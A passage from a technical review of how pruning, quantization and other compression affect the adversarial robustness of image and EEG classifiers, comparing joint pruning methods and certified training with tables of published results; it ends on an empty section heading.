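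For their gradient-based attack, Jordao and Pedrini used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step to increase the loss, whereas PGD takes many. They set the budget at 8/255. A classifier with no adversarial training normally has almost no resistance to a multi-step attack at that budget, and an ordinarily trained vision transformer scored 0% in Barsbey and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that much of the accuracy Jordao and Pedrini measured came from the weakness of the attack. Their gain could disappear under a multi-step attack.

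The smaller architecture itself seems to help against FGSM, and extra training seems to explain little of the gain. Jordao and Pedrini also trained the pruned architecture from scratch. With as many epochs as the original, it gained 3.64 points against this attack, almost the same as the fine-tuned copy. With twice as many, it gained 1.64.

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, provide a better test because they used multi-step attacks and computed each one on the pruned network itself. They repeatedly removed half the remaining weights and retrained to convergence, without adversarial training. For a ResNet18 on ordinary photographs, deleting the smallest individual weights gave these results:

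| Weights remaining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 0.5/255 | Robust accuracy, PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.57% | 55.23% | 34.77% |
| 1/2 | 86.21% | 56.88% | 37.73% |
| 1/4 | 86.58% | 56.25% | 34.69% |
| 1/8 | 86.82% | 52.42% | 25.78% |
| 1/16 | 86.01% | 42.81% | 15.78% |

The gains at one half are two or three points, and each run tested only 256 images, so one image changes a run's result by about 0.4 points. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise, but gains this small are still weak evidence that mild pruning defends a network. The 19-point loss at one sixteenth is far too large for the small sample to explain. It occurred even though the network had been retrained and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the original's.

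Weight norms help reconcile these results with the theory, because the bound depends on both the total size of the weights and how concentrated they are. A compression method can change the two in opposite directions. If we shrink every weight in layer B by 30%, its factors become 4.9 and 0.7, so it amplifies a perturbation slightly less than layer A does. (The clean signal shrinks too, so this isn't necessarily a real gain.) Barsbey and colleagues observed these opposing effects with a common penalty that both shrinks weights and concentrates them in a few neurons. Robustness rose slightly at very low penalties, then fell as the effect of concentration outweighed that of shrinking.

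Robustness also depends on where weight becomes concentrated. When an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in a neuron's input is $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. Four weights of 0.5 have the same sum of squares as a single weight of 1, but their absolute sum is 2 instead of 1. Concentrating weight within a neuron can therefore reduce sensitivity to such attacks, while concentrating it in a few neurons increases it. In the paper's experiments, a penalty that encouraged unstructured sparsity offset some of the harm from neuron-level compressibility, but not from spectral compressibility.

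This favours unstructured pruning over filter pruning, but Merkle and colleagues found that filter pruning gave the best results against an attack that limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. Some filter-pruned versions were more robust than the unpruned network even at high compression. The theory doesn't explain this well. In a smaller experiment, *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) reports no significant gain in robustness from pruning 10% of the weights in models that rate image quality.

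### Quantization and stacked reductions

In the 2023 evidence review by Pavlitska and colleagues, results vary by method. Among pruning studies that didn't build robustness into the procedure, some found that pruning harmed robustness and others, including Jordao and Pedrini's, found that it helped. In a study by Ye and colleagues that combined pruning with adversarial training, removing individual weights worked best and removing filters worst, as the theory would predict for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The review also found that, beyond some compression ratio, robustness fairly consistently falls before clean accuracy does. Merkle and colleagues' figures follow the same order.

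The evidence on quantization is thinner. The review's table lists six studies, one of which tested blur and noise instead of attacks. Without adversarial training, quantization increased robustness in some cases and reduced it in others. Lin, Gan and Han found in 2019 that conventional quantization of activations, the numbers passed between layers, reduced robustness. When they also limited how much each layer could amplify its input, the quantized network was more robust than the full-precision one. The compressibility theory also involves this amplification, although it covers only pruning and low-rank approximation.

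Developers of very small models often apply several reductions to the same network. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested quantization, pruning and clustering separately and together. Clustering groups similar weights and stores one shared value for each group. The researchers perturbed both training and test data with FGSM and PGD, and evaluated the models under adversarial training. The reductions generally lowered robustness, but combining them was no worse than applying them individually, and some techniques improved resistance to small perturbations.

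One possible reason is that clustering and quantization both replace weights with nearby values from a small set, so the second step may have little left to change. The result is mildly encouraging for someone who has already accepted one reduction and wants to add another. It also fits Barsbey and colleagues' suggestion to combine moderate pruning with quantization or distillation instead of pruning heavily, though they did not test this.

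### Attacks that transfer between original and copy

Transfer matters in both directions, because an attacker may have only the original or only the copy. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured both directions for small networks that classify brain signals into four imagined movements. They defined transfer efficiency as

$$TE = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

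with every accuracy measured on the target model. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack does as much damage as a direct one.

EEGNet's clean accuracy was 57.39% at full precision, 58.38% after pruning half the weights and fine-tuning, and 57.42% after 8-bit post-training quantization. Under direct PGD attacks, accuracy was 22.83%, 23.60% and 22.57% respectively, so neither compression method meaningfully changed the network's robustness. Transfer efficiency, the accuracy loss from an attack prepared on another version divided by the loss from a direct attack, was 0.994 and 0.997 between the full-precision and 8-bit versions. It was 0.963 from the full-precision network to the pruned one and 0.928 in the other direction. An attack prepared on the full-precision network thus removed about 33.5 of the 34.8 percentage points that a direct attack removed from the pruned network's accuracy.

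The direction of the gradients that attacks follow may explain this result. Rounding to 8 bits left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original model's gradients (1 means identical directions), while pruning and fine-tuning changed it slightly, with a similarity of 0.921. The researchers also ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices, where 95–98% of predictions matched those from the simulation.

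Image classifiers show a similar pattern, with more variation. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) found only marginal differences between attacks on 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models. *Understanding the Interactions between Adversarial Attacks and Neural Network Compression* (2019) found that attacks transferred both ways between original and compressed networks, but that examples made on extremely sparse networks no longer worked on the original. In Jordao and Pedrini's tests, an FGSM attack made on the unpruned ResNet56 left the pruned copy with 32.73% accuracy, compared with 25.28% under a direct attack. The same images left MobileNetV2, a different architecture, with 52.55%. Filter pruning and long fine-tuning weakened the transferred attack, but it still worked much better on the pruned copy than on an unrelated model.

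Testing a pruned model only on adversarial images computed against the original model makes it look safer than it is, because an attacker who has the pruned model can compute attacks against it directly. In the EEGNet experiment, pruning gave essentially no protection against these direct attacks.

### Compressing without regard to robustness

A reasonable first assumption is that an 8-bit quantized classifier keeps most of the original's robustness, along with any flaws. There is much less evidence here about 4-bit or 2-bit classifiers. Heavy pruning is riskier because it can make direct attacks much more effective without changing clean accuracy.

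A developer who looks only at clean accuracy may choose the wrong amount of compression. In Merkle and colleagues' results, clean accuracy peaks with one eighth of the weights remaining. That version has 0.6 points more clean accuracy than the version with half the weights, but about 12 points less robust accuracy at 1/255. Measuring robust accuracy at each pruning level would reveal this loss, and the developer could stop pruning earlier. If the larger version doesn't fit on the device, the developer has to change how weights are selected for pruning, for example by adding a robustness objective.

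## Pruning a network together with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes weights by small amounts along a gradient, but a pruning mask either keeps a weight or deletes it, so the mask has no gradient. The methods below share roughly the same goal, to minimize the adversarial loss of a network with at most $k$ weights, and differ mainly in how they work around the missing gradient when searching for that network.

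### Alternating between training and pruning

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard constrained problem into two easier ones. Their solver keeps two versions of the weights. The network in training, $\theta$, can take any values, while its sparse copy $z$ must satisfy the size limit. A third list, $u$, accumulates the disagreement between them. Each round has three steps:

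$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi_S(\theta + u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \theta - z$$

The first step is adversarial training with a penalty, of strength $\rho$, that pulls the network towards its sparse copy. In the second step, $\Pi_S$ keeps the largest entries of $\theta + u$ and sets the rest to zero. The third step updates the record of how the network and its copy differ. After enough rounds, most of the weights that are zero in the sparse copy are close to zero in the network. Deleting them then does little damage, and further adversarial training repairs some of that damage.

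Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.50 and 0.40, and can keep only one. After the first round, the sparse copy is (0.50, 0) and the record of disagreement is (0, 0.40), so the penalty pushes the second weight down. If the adversarial loss hardly depends on that weight, it might fall to 0.05. Then $\theta + u$ is (0.50, 0.45), and the solver still keeps the first weight. If the network needs the second weight to resist attacks, it might fall only to 0.30. Then $\theta + u$ is (0.50, 0.70), and the solver keeps the second weight. The adversarial loss can therefore change which weight is kept, even though the solver selects only by size.

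ATMC, the 2019 method from *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, applies the same kind of alternation to a wider set of compressed networks. It writes the weight matrix of each layer $l$ as $U_l V_l + C_l$, a product of two matrices plus a correction, and imposes two limits:

$$\sum_{l} \left( \|U_l\|_0 + \|V_l\|_0 + \|C_l\|_0 \right) \le k, \qquad |U_l|_0,\; |V_l|_0,\; |C_l|_0 \le 2^b$$

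Here $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of a matrix and $|\cdot|_0$ counts its *different* nonzero values. The first limit covers pruning and factorization. It applies to the whole network, so some layers can keep a larger share of their weights than others. The second limit covers quantization. With $b = 4$, each matrix can use at most sixteen different nonzero values, which the solver chooses freely rather than from an evenly spaced grid. Adversarial training can therefore adjust to the rounding as well as to the missing weights. The survey by Piras and colleagues covers pruning methods but not ATMC, so the retest described below doesn't rank it.

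### Learning which weights to keep

HYDRA freezes the network's weights while it learns the importance scores described earlier. It updates every score, including those of weights currently left out, so a weight that has dropped out can return. Adversarial fine-tuning of the surviving weights follows. (The search accepts other losses too, including those used for certified robustness.)

The starting scores mattered as much as the objective. *HYDRA* tested pruning on VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10. With 90% of the weights removed, deleting the smallest weights, a rule that ignores robustness, gave 47.7% robust accuracy. HYDRA's robust objective gave 49.5% when each score started in proportion to its weight, but only about 45% when the scores started at random. With 99% of the weights removed, even the random starts did better than deleting the smallest weights, with about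 36.5% against 34.1%, and the proportional start reached 41.7%. The random starts show how a joint search can miss a good solution, the risk noted earlier.

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, made that share trainable too. Their method, HARP, adjusts the scores $S$ and a setting $r$ for each layer that determines how much of the layer survives:

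$$\min_{r,\,S} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) \; + \; \gamma \, \max\left\{ \frac{\|m\|_0}{a\,p} - 1,\; 0 \right\}$$

In the second term, $a$ is the share of the network's $p$ weights that the developer wants to keep. If the target is 1% and the network currently keeps 3%, the term equals $2\gamma$. It falls to zero once the network reaches the target, so it no longer favors further pruning. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the target share, which prevents the search from deleting an entire layer.

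HARP starts by keeping 10% of every layer, with $\gamma$ small so that robustness dominates at first. It then raises $\gamma$ in steps until the network reaches its target size, and spends the remaining epochs lowering the adversarial loss at that size. The network never reached its target with steps of 0.001, and steps of 1.0 limited the improvement in accuracy.

### Pruning and regrowing during training

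FlyingBird, introduced in *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), keeps the network sparse throughout training. It starts with a random mask at the final sparsity and trains the remaining weights adversarially. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest of these weights and restores an equal number of masked ones, chosen by the gradient rule described earlier. Restored weights start at zero. The number exchanged shrinks during training, so the network's structure gradually settles.

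Chen and colleagues used pruning to reduce overfitting as well as network size. Adversarial training tends to overfit, with robust accuracy improving on the training images while it stagnates or falls on new ones, and they found that sparsity reduced this gap. A variant called FlyingBird+ uses the gap to set the sparsity. It prunes more if the gap has widened in most of the last few epochs, and restores more weights if the loss on held-out images has stopped changing. Pruning can therefore support the defence to some extent, at least in networks large enough to overfit.

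### Joint pruning against pruning and retraining

Ye and colleagues compared their joint method with the conventional pipeline of adversarial training, then pruning, then retraining. They used CIFAR-10 and versions of ResNet18 with different numbers of filters per layer. Width 16 is the ordinary network, and width 1 has a sixteenth as many filters. Each remaining filter also has a sixteenth as many inputs, so width 1 has roughly one weight for every 256 in width 16. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

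| Width before and after | Prune, then retrain | Joint method | Joint gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 60.26% / 36.18% | 64.17% / 37.99% | +1.81 |
| 8 to 1 | 60.40% / 37.05% | 64.52% / 38.01% | +0.96 |
| 4 to 1 | 62.49% / 36.77% | 64.36% / 37.78% | +1.01 |
| 2 to 1 | 64.39% / 38.05% | 64.53% / 37.90% | −0.15 |
| 16 to 2 | 69.47% / 42.14% | 71.80% / 42.86% | +0.72 |
| 16 to 4 | 78.59% / 46.17% | 78.85% / 47.19% | +1.02 |
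| 16 to 8 | 80.79% / 46.40% | 81.83% / 48.00% | +1.60 |

The gap between the methods is mostly smaller when the network's width is reduced less. It disappears when width goes from 2 to 1, but the gap from 16 to 8 is almost as large as the gap from 16 to 1. In the three combinations omitted from the table (4 to 2, 8 to 2 and 8 to 4), the methods differed by at most 0.30 points of robust accuracy.

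However, a developer who wants a width-1 network doesn't have to start at width 16. Pruning and retraining a width-2 network with the sequential pipeline gave 38.05% robust accuracy, about the same as the joint method's best result from any starting width (38.01%), with almost identical clean accuracy. At width 2, the best robust accuracies were also close, at 43.34% for the sequential pipeline and 43.17% for the joint method. So for the two smallest networks, the joint method's advantage is that it is less sensitive to a poor choice of starting width. At widths 4 and 8, it still leads by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

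Even those leads need some caution, because Ye and colleagues give one figure per combination and don't state how long they retrained. Extra adversarial training may explain part of the gain. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran the ADMM method repeatedly on the same type of network at 99% sparsity, the results had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. A lead of more than a point is therefore probably not due to chance, but a difference of 0.15 points could easily be.

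Both approaches beat adversarially training a small network from scratch, which gave 57.16% clean and 34.40% robust accuracy at width 1. The gap was much larger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the smallest network reached 11.35% on both measures, the score for answering "1" every time. Changing the optimiser or starting weights rarely helped. Using the joint method to prune a network four times as wide down to the same size gave 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues suggest that large networks are easier to train adversarially, and that pruning then preserves a solution that training a small network from scratch couldn't have found.

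### Retesting the methods under one attack

Studies of pruning methods have used different networks, sparsities and attacks, so their published figures are hard to compare. Piras and colleagues pruned the same networks to the same sparsities with every method whose code they could run. They then tested the results with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, which lowered several published robustness figures. These are their results for unstructured pruning of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8/255$:

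| Method | When it prunes | Robust accuracy before pruning | Robust accuracy, 90% removed | Robust accuracy, 99% removed | Clean accuracy, 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | After training | 44.42% | 43.68% | 37.21% | 71.17% |
| HYDRA | After training | 46.92% | 43.34% | 38.80% | 72.21% |
| HARP | After training | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.50% | 83.11% |
| FlyingBird | During training | No dense model | 46.49% | 42.02% | 75.40% |

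HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, here and on VGG16. HARP prunes after training and FlyingBird prunes during it, so the timing of pruning doesn't explain their lead.

Part of HARP's lead comes from its dense starting network, which was about 5 points more robust than the one behind the ADMM results. At 90% sparsity, HARP leads ADMM by only 1.7 points and has lost more of its original robustness (4.1 points against 0.7), so its advantage there comes from better adversarial training before pruning. At 99% sparsity, HARP has still lost only 4.0 points, compared with 7.2 for ADMM and 8.1 for HYDRA, so its pruning method also contributes to the lead. On VGG16 at 99% sparsity, the losses were 3.1 points for HARP, 7.2 for HYDRA and 10.3 for ADMM. FlyingBird has no dense starting network, so the effects of initial training and pruning can't be separated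 in its result.

The ranking also depends on the size of the perturbation. Piras and colleagues measured how robust accuracy falls as perturbations grow. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. The most robust method at 8/255 may therefore not be the best choice for a developer whose specification is 4/255, as in the earlier example of an image filter.

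For structured pruning, which often suits phones better, a different method, TwinRep, did best. It writes every weight as a product of two trainable numbers, $w = ab$, during adversarial training. The usual penalty on large weights then becomes $a^2 + b^2$, whose smallest value for a given $w$ is $2|w|$. Penalising absolute size pushes many weights close to zero, so deleting them does little harm. With 90% of ResNet18's filter weights removed, TwinRep had 44.30% robust accuracy, HARP 41.59% and ADMM 37.30%. TwinRep led HARP by more on VGG16, with 42.14% against 35.62%.

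### How many weights each layer keeps

HARP and FlyingBird both let sparsity differ between layers, and Piras and colleagues suspect that this is why these two methods perform best. The layer sizes in ResNet18 make this plausible. Its first layer, in the CIFAR-10 version, has 1,728 weights in 64 filters. Removing 99% of the weights in every layer leaves only 17 in the first, so at least 47 of its filters are empty and most of the image information is lost there. Removing 99% of the weights across the whole network leaves about 110,000 of about 11 million, and keeping the entire first layer would use less than 2% of those.

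In an extreme case, Zhao and Wressnegger found that BCS-P, another method that prunes during training, left two weights in VGG16's first layer at 99.9% sparsity. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

A developer can vary sparsity between layers without any extra training. LAMP (layer-adaptive magnitude pruning) gives each weight a score and deletes the lowest scores across the whole network:

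$$\text{score}(w_j) = \frac{w_j^2}{\sum_{i:\,|w_i| \ge |w_j|} w_i^2}$$

The sum covers the weights in the same layer that are at least as large as the one being scored. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are $9/9 = 1$, $4/13 \approx 0.31$ and $1/14 \approx 0.07$. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten changes none of its scores, so a layer isn't pruned more heavily just because its weights are small. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, so pruning doesn't remove any layer entirely.

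Piras and colleagues added this rule to plain magnitude pruning. On ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy rose from 30.04% to 36.98%, close to the 37.21% that ADMM reached with uniform sparsity. On VGG16 it rose from 27.52% to 33.07%, above ADMM's 31.30%. This method is sequential, because neither the size of a weight nor its LAMP score depends on the adversarial loss. Joint methods may therefore have looked better in older comparisons partly because the sequential baseline divided its weights badly between layers.

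Joint methods also improve when sparsity varies by layer. Zhao and Wressnegger used several methods to prune the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet18 to 99% sparsity, then measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Using LAMP to set each layer's sparsity raised HYDRA's accuracy from 45.84% to 50.07% and ADMM's from 42.31% to 48.28%. HARP reached 50.36%, so LAMP's rule, which needs no training, closed nearly all of the gap between HYDRA and HARP.

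An ablation of HARP tested the two decisions separately. Learning only how much of each layer to keep, while choosing weights by size, gave 46.64%. Learning only the scores that select individual weights, with the same sparsity in every layer, gave 43.69%. Learning both gave 50.36%, so choosing individual weights under the adversarial loss added 3.7 points to what learned layer shares achieved alone. On VGG16 it added 2.0 points. This is better evidence for joint selection than the benchmark ranking, because every variant started from the same dense network. At 99.9% sparsity, however, learning only the scores helped more (35.92% on ResNet18) than learning only the layer shares (27.54%).

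On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LAMP's shares instead lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy under PGD from 12.35% to 9.71% at 99% sparsity. HARP, which kept more weights in the early layers and the last one, reached 14.67%. A developer who uses a fixed rule should compare it with uniform sparsity on their own task.

The near-lossless results at 99% depend heavily on CIFAR-10 being an easy task for a network of this size, and HARP lost much more accuracy at that level on ImageNet. The dense ResNet50 classified 60.25% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 28.79% under AutoAttack. HARP's version with 90% of the weights removed scored 55.21% and 22.57%, and the one with 99% removed scored 34.62% and 11.24%.

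### The best case for separate steps

Like LAMP, Robust Bird, also from Chen and colleagues, is a way to strengthen a sequential pipeline, and it prunes before adversarial training. It trains a network briefly on ordinary images and records after each epoch which weights magnitude pruning would keep. When that set stops changing much, it fixes the set as the pruning mask and trains the remaining weights adversarially. In the benchmark's tests at 99% sparsity, Robust Bird reached 37.08% robust accuracy on ResNet18, about the same as ADMM, and 37.46% on VGG16, above both ADMM and HYDRA. However, Piras and colleagues list adversarial training for the mask search as well, so they may have tested a different variant from the one Chen and colleagues emphasise.

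Someone who downloads a robust network may lack the compute for more adversarial training. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with PwoA, which trains the pruned network to match the original's output probabilities on unmodified images. A second loss term discourages the inner layers from carrying information about the image that doesn't help predict its label. Jian and colleagues report that competing methods needed four to seven times as much training time to reach similar robustness.

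PwoA works well only for some networks and sparsities. The benchmark applied it to the same dense networks as HARP, so their results are directly comparable. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, the two had nearly equal robust accuracy, with 45.35% for PwoA and 45.40% for HARP. At 99% sparsity, PwoA fell to 28.95% while HARP stayed at 45.50%. On VGG16, PwoA fell from 45.09% before pruning to 30.49% at 90% sparsity. Copying a robust network's answers to ordinary images can apparently preserve much of its robustness if the pruned network still has enough capacity. Measuring clean accuracy wouldn't show when this stops working, because PwoA's 90% version of ResNet18 was more accurate on clean images than the original.

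The sequential option that takes the least compute is to compress an ordinary network, then add the defence in a few final epochs. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, using three epochs of adversarial training after either filter pruning or 8-bit post-training quantization. On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning of a compressed network took about 10 minutes on their hardware, compared with about 118 minutes for full adversarial training. After fine-tuning, ResNet18 had 82.62% clean and 56.56% robust accuracy with 50% pruning, and 84.21% and 60.03% with quantization. Full adversarial training of the uncompressed network gave 85.77% and 57.93%.

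Those figures probably don't hold up under a strong attack. If they did, joint optimisation would be hard to justify. They apparently come from a 20-step PGD attack, and they are well above the roughly 50% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured on a ResNet18 with much longer adversarial training. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues used a reduced version of AutoAttack on a larger network, the quantized and fine-tuned copy had 20.77% robust accuracy, compared with 19.99% for the fully trained original. The copy matched the original, but both were much less robust than the benchmark's dense ResNet18 networks, which had between 43% and 50% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Three epochs may therefore recover what a short adversarial training run achieves, but still fall far short of a well-trained robust network.

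The same experiments give clearer evidence that developers should retrain a pruned network with adversarial rather than ordinary fine-tuning. A pruned copy of an adversarially trained ResNet18 had 35.31% robust accuracy before retraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary images raised its clean accuracy from 74.95% to 89.31% but cut its robust accuracy to 3.26%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy to 57.13%. The size of this recovery depends heavily on the attack, but robust accuracy collapses after ordinary fine-tuning even under a mild attack. The recovery conflicts with the experiment by Barsbey and colleagues described earlier, in which even adversarial fine-tuning reduced robustness relative to clean accuracy, so a developer should measure robustness before and after adversarial fine-tuning.

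For 8-bit quantization, adversarial training and quantization worked better as separate steps. Rounding an adversarially trained ResNet18 to 8 bits left its robust accuracy essentially unchanged at 58.08%, and fine-tuning it afterwards brought no gain. Training jointly, by combining quantization-aware training with adversarial training, gave 55.38%. At 4 bits, joint training kept more of both clean and robust accuracy on ResNet18 but failed completely on a small eight-layer network. This suggests that, as with pruning, joint training starts to help once compression substantially reduces accuracy, although one study of two networks can't establish it.

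### What the joint search adds to the cost

Joint pruning can add little training time, because most of the time goes to adversarial training that the conventional pipeline also needs. Zhao and Wressnegger count 220 epochs each for HYDRA and HARP, of which 100 train the dense network, 20 search for the mask and 100 fine-tune the result. Magnitude pruning with the same training before and after would take 200, so the joint search adds about 10%. ADMM takes longer, with 100 epochs for its pruning stage and 300 in total.

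Some of the added training can also be avoided. At 99% sparsity, HARP came close to its final accuracy after the 20-epoch search, before any fine-tuning, so a developer who already has a robust dense network could stop much earlier. FlyingBird avoids dense training, and Chen and colleagues calculate that their sparse methods save 80–88% of the arithmetic in training. However, ordinary processors run only slightly faster when the zeros are scattered among the weights, so training time would fall by much less.

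## Training a network to keep its robustness guarantees after compression

A network that withstands AutoAttack may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certification rules this out with a proof for a given image and perturbation size, but each proof applies to only one set of weights. Compression changes the weights, so a developer has to repeat the proof for the compressed network, and it may fail.

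### Proving robustness with intervals

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values that an attacker can give each input and works out the range of each neuron's output. For example, a neuron with weights 0.34 and −0.26 and inputs 0.5 and 0.4 outputs $0.170 - 0.104 = 0.066$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the output can move by at most $0.1 \times (0.34 + 0.26) = 0.06$, so it stays between 0.006 and 0.126. If the network answers correctly whenever this output is positive, this proves that no permitted attack succeeds. The same calculation for a whole layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns input ranges with centre $c$ and radius $r$ into output ranges with centre $Wc + b$ and radius $|W|\,r$.

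Rounding these weights to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 and −0.3. The output falls to 0.03, so the clean prediction is still correct. But the output's range is now −0.03 to 0.09, so the proof fails. In this case a real attack exists, since inputs of 0.4 and 0.5 give −0.03.

With more layers, a proof can fail even when no attack exists, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. If two neurons always output the same number, between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their intervals gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Complete verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases until they find a proof or an attack, though they can run out of time.

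Certified training uses the bounds as a loss. If $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper bound on the score of a wrong class $i$ and $\underline{o}_y$ the lower bound on the score of the correct class, the network learns to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\Big)$$

Training on the full range of inputs makes a network easier to certify but lowers its clean accuracy. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced a compromise called SABR, which finds an adversarial example with PGD and computes intervals only for a small box around it. A worse adversarial example may lie outside the box, so the loss alone does not prove robustness. A verifier provides the certificate after training by checking the whole permitted region.

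On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, SABR reached 52.38% clean and 35.13% certified accuracy. HARP's 99%-sparse network kept about 83% clean accuracy, but without a guarantee. The architectures differ, but training for a guarantee at this perturbation size evidently lowers clean accuracy a lot, even before compression.

### Training the full network and its compressed copies together

Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, introduced CACTUS, which applies certified training to a set $\mathcal{C}$ containing the full network and one or more compressed copies:

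$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CACTUS}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}(c) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}}(c) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cert}}$ is SABR's loss, and $\alpha$ is 0.75 for most of training. For each batch of images, the training code prunes the current network to a randomly chosen sparsity between 25% and 75%. It then computes both losses on the full and pruned versions, averages them, and updates the shared weights. A weight missing from the pruned copy still receives updates through the full network, so it can grow and return when a later batch gets a new mask.

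HYDRA searches for a pruning mask that suits fixed weights, whereas CACTUS always deletes the smallest weights and trains the network to suit that rule. The defence still affects which weights are removed, so the method is joint.

### Worst-case weight changes in place of rounding

Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS trains with a small change to the weights in place of rounding. It searches for the change $\Delta$ that raises the combined loss most, with no weight moving by more than $\eta$, and then updates the network to lower the loss with the changed weights. This resembles adversarial training, but the perturbation applies to the weights instead of the image.

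The justification is a short theorem. Rounding to a grid with step $q$ moves each weight by at most $q/2$. If $q \le 2\eta$, the rounded weights $\theta_q$ lie inside the region that the search covers, and the maximum over a region is at least as large as the value at any point in it:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\theta_q)$$

A low worst-case loss therefore implies a low loss after rounding. But the training code only approximates the maximum, by following gradients. Suppose the true maximum is 2.0, the rounded network's loss is 1.5, and the search finds a change that gives 1.2. Training then uses a loss lower than the rounded network's, so a low training loss no longer guarantees a low loss after rounding. The theorem also assumes that rounding the weights is the only change, so it doesn't cover weights that the clamp cuts off or the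 rounding of activations. Even an exact maximum would not certify the rounded network, because SABR's loss is not a proof of robustness.

The size of the rounding error can sometimes give a guarantee directly. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) studies networks that compute an answer by iterating until the values settle. It derives a single check on the size of the weight change that determines whether a quantized network will still converge. On handwritten digits, post-training quantization to 3 or 4 bits made the networks diverge, while 5 or more bits kept them convergent, as the check predicted. The guarantee covers only convergence, and the check depends on the special structure of these networks.

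### Results after pruning

Xu and Singh trained separate CACTUS networks for pruning and quantization. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Version | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, trained for pruning | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.97% / 34.76% |
| 50% removed, structured | 51.27% / 33.62% | 51.92% / 34.25% |
| 70% removed, structured | 46.20% / 22.38% | 50.76% / 30.41% |
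| 70% removed, unstructured | 49.96% / 31.73% | 51.94% / 32.46% |
| Uncompressed, trained for quantization | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.27% / 32.65% |
| 16-bit | 45.35% / 12.11% | 48.16% / 31.89% |
| 8-bit | 42.18% / 1.12% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

SABR is slightly better than CACTUS without compression. After 70% structured pruning, CACTUS has a clear lead of 8 points in certified accuracy, even though its training used only unstructured pruning. After 70% unstructured pruning, its certified lead is only 0.73 points. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.24 points for SABR and 1.08 for CACTUS, so that lead could easily be due to chance. The two-point lead in clean accuracy is more likely to be real.

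The paper also reports SABR's results inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. One appendix table gives SABR's accuracy as 51.65% / 34.52% uncompressed and 49.96% / 31.73% at 50% sparsity, but the main results give those same pairs for 50% and 70% unstructured pruning, respectively. The appendix gives 47.23% / 28.89% at 70%, which would make CACTUS's lead in certified accuracy 3.6 points.

The SABR comparison also lacks an important baseline, a SABR network retrained after pruning. Xu and Singh describe no such retraining, so their SABR result represents the weaker "defend, then compress" pipeline. Retraining the pruned network with SABR's loss might close some of the 8-point gap.

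In *Boost Embodied AI Models with Robust Compression Boundary*, Yu, Chen and Gan (2025) compressed a driving model to 8 bits, using corrupted images during compression. The compressed model scored 63.8 on object detection in rain, compared with 57.2 for the full-precision original. The extra data may explain the gain, because they didn't compare their model with an ordinary compressed model fine-tuned on the same images. The study also contains no robustness certificates.

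### Why the 8-bit baseline collapsed

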